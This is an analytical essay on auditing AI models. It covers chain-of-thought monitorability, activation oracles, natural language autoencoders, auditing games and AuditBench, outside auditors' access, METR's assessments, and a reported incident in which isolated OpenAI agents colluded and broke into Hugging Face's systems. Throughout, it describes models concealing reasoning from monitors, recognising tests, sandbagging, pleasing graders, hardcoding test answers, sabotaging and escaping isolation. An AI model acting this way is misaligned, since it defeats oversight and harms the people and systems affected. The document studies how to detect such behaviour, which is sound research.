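During training, a model may find a shortcut that earns a reward. If the reward is the same whether or not the model's chain of thought mentions the shortcut, training will strengthen the shortcut without encouraging mention of it. Chen and colleagues saw this in models that reinforcement learning had taught to exploit hints. The models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, according to Young. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites another study in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

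*Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that similar training can improve monitorability. Both findings can be true, because a chain of thought can become less complete while revealing more about the things a monitor checks. The effect probably depends on what the developer trains the model to do.

Rewarding the chain of thought directly is a greater risk. A developer that penalises suspicious reasoning may teach the model to write innocent-looking text without changing what it does. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, but the model's ability to control how its chain of thought looks increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Before outsiders rely on a model's chain of thought, they need to know whether the developer graded it in training, and they currently have only the developer's own statement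 to go on.

### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

Developers of closed models often show users a summary of the chain of thought, usually written by another model, instead of the raw text. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw text in deciding to hide o1's raw chain of thought. Competition matters because a rival could train its own model on the raw text. Monitoring matters because a developer that shows customers the raw text has an incentive to train the model to make it presentable, which could make it less informative. This is a good reason to hide the text from customers, but a much weaker reason to hide it from auditors.

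Someone who reads only a summary of a chain of thought can't tell whether the model never mentioned a hint or the summary left it out. Young's results give some idea of how much a reader can miss without the raw text. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but his prompts told the models to select an answer, so many may have given only that. A good summary would also mention more than a bare answer does.

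Summaries also make it harder to repeat a developer's tests. OpenAI has published datasets and code from its monitorability tests, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. Researchers can run the public tests on open models, but to check the result for Astra they would need its raw chains of thought, which Apollo Research, for example, could see for two days. Researchers who saw only summaries might not notice that many of the chains were nearly empty.

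### Models that answer questions about activations

If the chain of thought can leave out the cause, an alternative is to have a model describe the activations themselves. This requires access to the activations, so outsiders can do it only with open models. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models to answer questions about the original's activations. They run the original model on a prompt, copy the activations from one layer, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a question:

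h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the copied activation and h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder. The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it. The question might be "Is this statement true?"

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions the original model had received or which words came next. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model, so outsiders could afford to repeat it. The trained oracles could recover some information that was in a model's weights but not in the prompt, including secret words that researchers had trained models not to reveal.

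An oracle can also give correct answers without learning anything about the model's reasoning. The activations contain a lot of information about the prompt, so the oracle may reconstruct the prompt and answer from that, as anyone who had read the prompt could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations provided no information beyond the original text.

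To make this less likely, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on questions about parts of a chain of thought that the model hadn't written yet. These oracles did better but still frequently invented details, and in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought. Asking repeatedly helped on the secret-word task, where single answers were right 46.6% of the time. In cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

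An oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't good evidence that the concept is absent, either. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuned oracles can fail to detect particular concepts even when the activations contain them. An auditor who uses a developer's oracle should first check that it can detect the concepts she is looking for.

### Turning activations into words and back

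Researchers can train oracles only on questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this limit by training two copies of a model together. A verbaliser turns an activation, h, into a written description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation, ĥ. Training minimises the average of

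loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. They first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information probably lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

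In one case, the method led researchers to a problem they could confirm in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The language appeared in the method's descriptions well before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

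Claims about what a model believes are much harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on a test of destructive coding, descriptions of Opus 4.6 showed signs that the model had recognised the test in 16% of cases, although the model never wrote that it had. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations. A case counted if any one of 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The rate also fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which suggests that the descriptions tracked something real. But the 26% probably includes many cases in which the model only recognised the format of a famous benchmark, which is different from suspecting a safety test.

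### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that being able to reconstruct an activation from a description doesn't show that the description is true. Someone can find a guest at a party from the description "the woman in the green coat" even if her coat is blue, as long as nobody else's looks greener. Similarly, a false description can contain enough information to pick out an activation. An experiment by Chalnev, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), supports this. His system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better at determining what the activations contained.

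Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their descriptions contained false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage on Korean history, one description included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Readers can check such claims against the prompt, but they have no equivalent way to check claims about the model's reasoning, which are the kind they need the method for.

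Newer versions reduce the problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbaliser with a model of all the activations that would fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction. This limited the growth of invented claims in three model families without making the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and gave the verbaliser activations from several layers and positions. They also tested whether descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued. Since training rewards reconstruction, this is some evidence for Šekrst and Geld's objection.

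Anthropic has published trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method. Running it on every token of a long conversation takes too much computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Anthropic advises using other methods to corroborate what the descriptions suggest. For example, if a description suggests that a model recognised a test, an auditor can make the test more realistic and see whether the model behaves differently.

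## Testing explanation tools on models with known flaws

Suppose an auditor runs an activation oracle on a model, and the oracle's answers suggest that the model has learned to please its graders instead of its users. Before she reports this, she needs to know the tool's hit rate (the share of flawed models in which it finds the flaw) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound models in which it reports a flaw).

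### How often an alarm is right

The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common the flaw is. With a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and a share p of models that have the flaw, the proportion of alarms that are right is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Assume a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a flaw in one model out of twenty. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the flaw, and the tool flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound models, so only 40 of its 135 alarms are right. The other rows below change one assumption at a time:

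| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of models with the flaw | Alarms that are right | Cleared models that have the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% | 34% | 0% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 10% | 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 89% | 18% |

When a flaw is rare, reducing false alarms does much more to make an alarm likely to be correct than catching every flawed model does. When there is already good reason to suspect a model, as in the last row, the auditor should worry more about wrongly clearing it. If a second tool with the same rates also sounded an alarm, the 30% would rise to 77%, but only if the two tools made their mistakes independently. Two tools that read the same activations may well be wrong about the same models.

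Researchers can't measure these rates on ordinary models. If a tool indicates that a commercial model has a hidden objective and nobody can confirm it, the result may be a false alarm or a real objective that everyone else missed. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it.

### Auditing games

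Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as reward-model sycophancy, which means pleasing the software that scores a model's answers during training. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the game, and teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active.

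Three of the four teams succeeded, but all four investigated the same model, so the 75% hit rate is weak evidence of how well teams would find other flaws. The game also included no unflawed models, so it couldn't measure a false-alarm rate.

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers turned the game into a repeatable test for AI agents. Another of their agents, built to assess Claude 4, held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave agents natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. These agents found the root cause of the Marks model's behaviour more often than agents without autoencoders, and could succeed without the model's training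 data, which earlier agents had needed. This is useful for outsiders, who seldom get the data, though they would still need the activations.

Two other games did include sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere looked for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities on a test. One team prepared two models that underperformed on purpose and three sound ones with odd habits meant to confuse the investigators. After up to 160 person-hours, the investigating team had classified only one of the five correctly, having flagged all three sound models but only one of the two sandbagging ones. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

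*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from Anthropic's own audit. A person working with an automated agent caught all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, whereas the team preparing the sandbagging models was trying to win, which probably explains much of the difference.

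Neither game is large enough to measure how often a method is right. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and one that flags 78% of benign models would still clear two out of two about 5% of the time.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of flawed models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

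The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and another model counted the investigation as a success if any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
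|---|---|
| Text completion: the target continues raw text outside the chat format (helper model writes the inputs) | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message (helper model writes the inputs) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the start of the target's answer is fixed in advance (helper model writes the inputs) | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
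| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

All but the last of these are black-box tools, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, although some commercial services don't allow text completion or prefilling. White-box tools also need the model's weights or activations. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens. These five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on the matching models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models given the stricter training.

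Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. On a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with the autoencoder. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 using text completion with the helper.

AuditBench reports hit rates but not false-alarm rates, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. An agent can also make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. A real auditor who made ten accusations against a developer, nine of them false, would soon lose credibility.

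### Finding evidence and using it

Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often neglected a good tool. They never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available without the helper. The helper contributed mainly by trying many varied inputs, which the agent could have done itself.

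Other tools distracted the auditing agents, so an auditor with more tools can do worse than one who only talks to the model. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue hypotheses from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

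Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. One model passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might do better. But human auditors have limited time too, so how often investigators succeed with a tool is more relevant to them than whether the tool's output contained a clue.

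### What a tool adds to asking

A white-box tool can seem to reveal something that the investigator could have learned by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed their test to separate what the tool adds from what the model's own answers reveal. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, with a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed facts. Some copies learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining it.

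An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Let D be those decisions, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The most that the tool can add to the best possible accuracy is

Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has D, V and X. If it is zero, even a perfect analyst gains nothing from the tool. To gain five percentage points, she needs at least 0.005 nats of new information (a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms).

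The table gives the agents' accuracy in per cent, with margins of error of about two points:

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No training in explaining | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
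| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models worked best when their answers were truthful and slightly hurt results when they weren't. Gradient methods helped in every condition, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients tracked which facts the model used to decide. The other tools mostly picked up which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the decision depended on them. The gradients' success fits what Bilodeau and colleagues found on simple tables of data.

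Even the gradient methods' advantage is modest. A program that took a majority vote among the decision trees consistent with the ten decisions reached 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching, without using the models' internals. The program relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know.

### Linear probes against sparse autoencoders

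White-box tools also have simpler competitors of their own. A linear probe is a classifier that computes

score = w · x + b

from an activation x, and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A probe can only look for something the researcher has already thought of, but it is very cheap.

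In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. They expected a classifier that used a few interpretable features to be less likely than an ordinary probe to learn accidental patterns in its training examples, but it did worse. According to unsigned notes on the work, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the unfamiliar prompts were new jailbreaks, and the ordinary probes were nearly perfect. The DeepMind team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this and parallel work.

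*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covers many more datasets and reaches a similar conclusion. Classifiers built on autoencoder features performed best on some datasets, but on average they did worse than ordinary logistic regression in each of the difficult conditions tested. Adding them to a combination of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. The researchers also used simple methods to reproduce several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. They note that earlier positive studies each examined a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations better but are not necessarily better for practical tasks.

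A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, replied that these results matter little to someone who uses autoencoders only to discover concepts nobody has labelled. The commenter also considered it unfair to test every task at one layer, since a few features might represent a concept well at a different layer, but still thought after seeing the results that the tools were much less useful in practice. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering, which is a different task from detection.

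Auditors often don't know what they are looking for, so a tool's ability to discover unknown features matters most to them. The evidence on this ability is mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. At that rate, failing to find a feature would be almost no evidence that a model lacks it.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) has a more encouraging result. Its method removes whatever a dictionary built from other models can explain, then trains a sparse autoencoder on what remains. The researchers planted three objectives, including one to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. However, they ranked features by comparing text in which the objective appeared with text in which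 it didn't. An auditor would first have to find such text, and if she had already noticed a model repeatedly recommending the same mousse, she would have little need for the feature.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Training a model on thousands of examples of a flaw and little else can leave traces of the subject in the model's activations, even when it is processing unrelated text. An investigator can then find a planted secret by looking for active concepts that have nothing to do with the prompt. Developers don't usually train models this way, so a natural flaw may leave no such trace, and tests on planted flaws can make white-box tools look better than they are.

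Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a flaw affects whether tools can find it. They used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They kept the strength of each quirk roughly equal across methods, so that a tool couldn't succeed just because one version showed its quirk more often. The tools' results still varied greatly. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed altered examples into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards, and generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. A tool's hit rate on one set of planted flaws is therefore a weak predictor of its hit rate on another.

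Planting flaws in a model can also affect black-box tests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied clinical models with planted biases and found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. But planted flaws aren't always easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model directly to sandbag lets it do so without reasoning about it in writing, so a chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to detect.

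In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that arises naturally in open models, instead of planting it, and tested its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because its inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

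Claude Opus 4.8 then received a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

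The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output included the link for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had helped develop activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result.

As they acknowledge, the test covers only causes that someone can check by editing the prompt. In those cases, an auditor could make the edit instead of using the tool. White-box tools would be most valuable where no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. They might work better on these harder questions, but their failure on easier ones gives auditors little reason to trust them.

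### What developers report, and what outsiders can repeat

Developers already use these tools on the harder questions. The system cards Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 include white-box evidence on whether a model, without saying so in its output, recognised a test, thought about its grader or had negative emotions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic qualifies most of these examples with warnings about how far to trust the tools. Those warnings are appropriate because nobody knows how often the tools raise false alarms on such questions.

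Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe findings from two of Anthropic's pre-release model audits. In training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, they found signs that the model was reasoning about how it would be graded without writing this down. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they investigated a case where a calculator tool gave the model a wrong answer and the model reported the correct one without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem.

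That explanation is plausible, but the white-box tool may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess the cause in each of four published case studies, including this one, from a description of the behaviour alone. A tool can still help by drawing attention to one guess among many. When Opus 4.6 answered in the wrong language, for example, the tool's descriptions prompted a search of the training data, which gave much firmer evidence than the descriptions. An outsider without the data couldn't have made that search.

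Outsiders can repeat much of the research on open models, because the models from AuditBench, *Pando*, the sandbagging game and *The Model Organism Lottery* have all been released. An auditor can measure a tool's hit rate on AuditBench before using it, and run it on the sound models from the sandbagging game to estimate roughly how often it raises false alarms. She can't run any of the white-box tools on Claude, and the early version of Opus 4.6 that switched languages was never released to the public.

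Editing prompts also works on closed models. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at about one or two dollars, so an outsider who finds a closed model behaving oddly can afford to test many possible causes in the prompt. If changing one detail changes the model's answer, the outsider can publish both prompts for others to check.

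## What outside auditors are allowed to see, and what they have found

Anyone can edit a prompt and compare the answers, but most other ways of examining a closed model require material only the developer can supply, such as raw chains of thought, activations or test records. Outside auditors mostly have to negotiate for this material, and what they receive largely determines which of the developer's claims they can check.

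### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. Grey-box access gives an auditor only some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each token. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, including code, training data and internal test results. An auditor may need this information even if she has all the weights, because the weights contain no record of whether the company followed its own release rules.

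In practice, developers grant access in smaller steps:

| What the auditor gets | Claims she can check | What she still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer published what it promised, and whether its figures agree with each other | Whether the figures are true |
| Queries to the product | That the product gives a certain output for a certain prompt | What it does with prompts nobody has tried |
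| Queries with safeguards switched off | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | Whether a more skilled tester would get more out of it |
| Raw chains of thought | Whether the model wrote about cheating, a test or its graders | What influenced the model without appearing in the text |
| Activations and weights | Whether changing a feature changes the output, and what further training brings out | How the developer trained and used the model |
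| Internal records and interviews | Whether the developer ran the tests it reported and followed its own rules | Anything missing from the records and interviews |
| A desk inside the company | Whether practice matches policy over weeks or months | Whether staff are deliberately hiding something |

Some testers get models with lowered safeguards because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion. OpenAI (2026) lowers them in some cyber evaluations to measure the model's underlying capability. This practice also has risks. In August, the company disclosed that models had exceeded the intended boundaries of tests at two outside testing partners.

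Developers also have reason to fear that an auditor will leak their weights. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights. This would allow interpretability research and further training, so in principle an outsider could trace features in a closed model. Software for such arrangements is at an early stage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one system, but only on small models that aren't in commercial use.

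### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone leave too much untested. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of twenty tokens, so testers have to guess which prompts matter, and they will probably miss a failure that depends on an unusual phrase. Queries also test the whole product at once. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the tester can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the request, and the difference would matter if someone stole the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the flaw behind them.

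*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself, they work on any kind of model, and they carry less risk for the developer than deeper access. The paper's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" is too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect record on a blackmail test depended partly on the model recognising the test, and testers may receive a different version of a model from the one the company releases.

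Neither paper claims that queries can answer every question. The more useful dispute is over what deeper access is good for. Casper and colleagues count interpretability among its main benefits, but in later tests on planted flaws, white-box explanation tools have seldom beaten well-chosen prompts. Casper and colleagues also argue for letting auditors train a model further, test it apart from its filters and see internal records. Those arguments don't depend on explanation tools, and ordinary access allows none of these activities.

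### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage co-founded AVERI, which, as Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, explains, is a nonprofit think tank that wants outside auditing of the most advanced AI to become effective and universal. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Duration and access | What the audit can detect | What the auditors take on trust |
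|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries with safeguards on or off, chains of thought, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, logs, incident records and interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | That their samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them |
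| AAL-3, high | Several years; all weights, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That their monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade them |

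An AAL-1 auditor might report that she queried a model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she could report that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-4 as infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

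The cost estimates are very rough. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from more audits.

Interpretability has a small role in the scheme. AAL-2 auditors can use a model's internals to look for sandbagging, but "comprehensive interpretability research" appears only at AAL-3. That seems about right for now, because many of the claims an auditor checks at AAL-2 concern what the company did. Even a perfect explanation of a model's activations couldn't show whether its developer left bad test results out of a report.

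An audit can also mislead by covering too little of the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its public service well but guards its model weights poorly. An auditor who tested only the service would find working safeguards, but a thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, and to withdraw their conclusions when the systems change.

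### METR's assessment of four companies

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do unsupervised and assesses the risks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies had to approve any of their non-public information that appeared in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. They received a draft a week before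 planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it withstand serious efforts to stop it. This conclusion applies only to February and March 2026, and METR expected agents to become substantially more capable of sustaining such a deployment within months.

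METR drew on its own tests, information from the companies, an exercise in which it tested Anthropic's defences from the inside, and published sources such as system cards. The executive summary mentions no analysis of activations or features. METR may have used some interpretability evidence indirectly, since Anthropic includes it in system cards, but it would then have been relying on Anthropic's analysis. Raw chains of thought are much better than the summaries that users get, though the hint experiments showed how much a chain of thought can omit.

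Even without a veto, the companies could influence the report, because any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. The report covers four companies, and readers can't know whether a fifth took part, saw its private report and withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to withdraw, the published conclusions will be too favourable.

Developers could also redact or anonymise non-public information. METR's redaction statement says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is much better than an unexplained gap, but readers must trust METR's judgment of what is important. METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to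 invite comparisons between companies. It says it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with developers.

Even so, METR (2026) told its supporters in June that the depth of its access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

### When the evidence stays secret

A later METR study had deeper access to one company, but its statement about redactions was less reassuring. METR spent several months investigating how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR also concluded that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

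METR stated that redactions removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge whether the faster pace will last. An outsider can cite the twofold acceleration as METR's judgement but can't fully check how METR got from its evidence to its conclusions, so the public has to rely on METR's reputation for a claim that many people will find alarming. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons for the redactions.

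METR also reviews developers' reports on their own risks. METR (2026) found in May that one section of Anthropic's February report, on the risk of its models automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with an account of the differences. Because the finding concerned an argument, METR could reach it by comparing the argument with the evidence offered. The case fits part of Bovens's definition of accountability, since an outsider questioned a company's account of itself and the company had to improve it, although METR couldn't impose any penalty.

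### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the agents. METR's *Featured Research* lists their report of 26 August as a brief investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". METR accepts no payment for such work. The agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other were central evidence. The written reasoning can suggest why an agent acted, but it may omit the real cause. A message is an action, and it becomes part of the input of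 any agent that reads it, so investigators can follow a plan from one agent to the next without knowing anything about the agents' activations. Messages are stronger evidence of how a plan spread than of why the first agent sent it.

The investigators initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually got six, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. If all three had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file, even without opening any of the chains of thought. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

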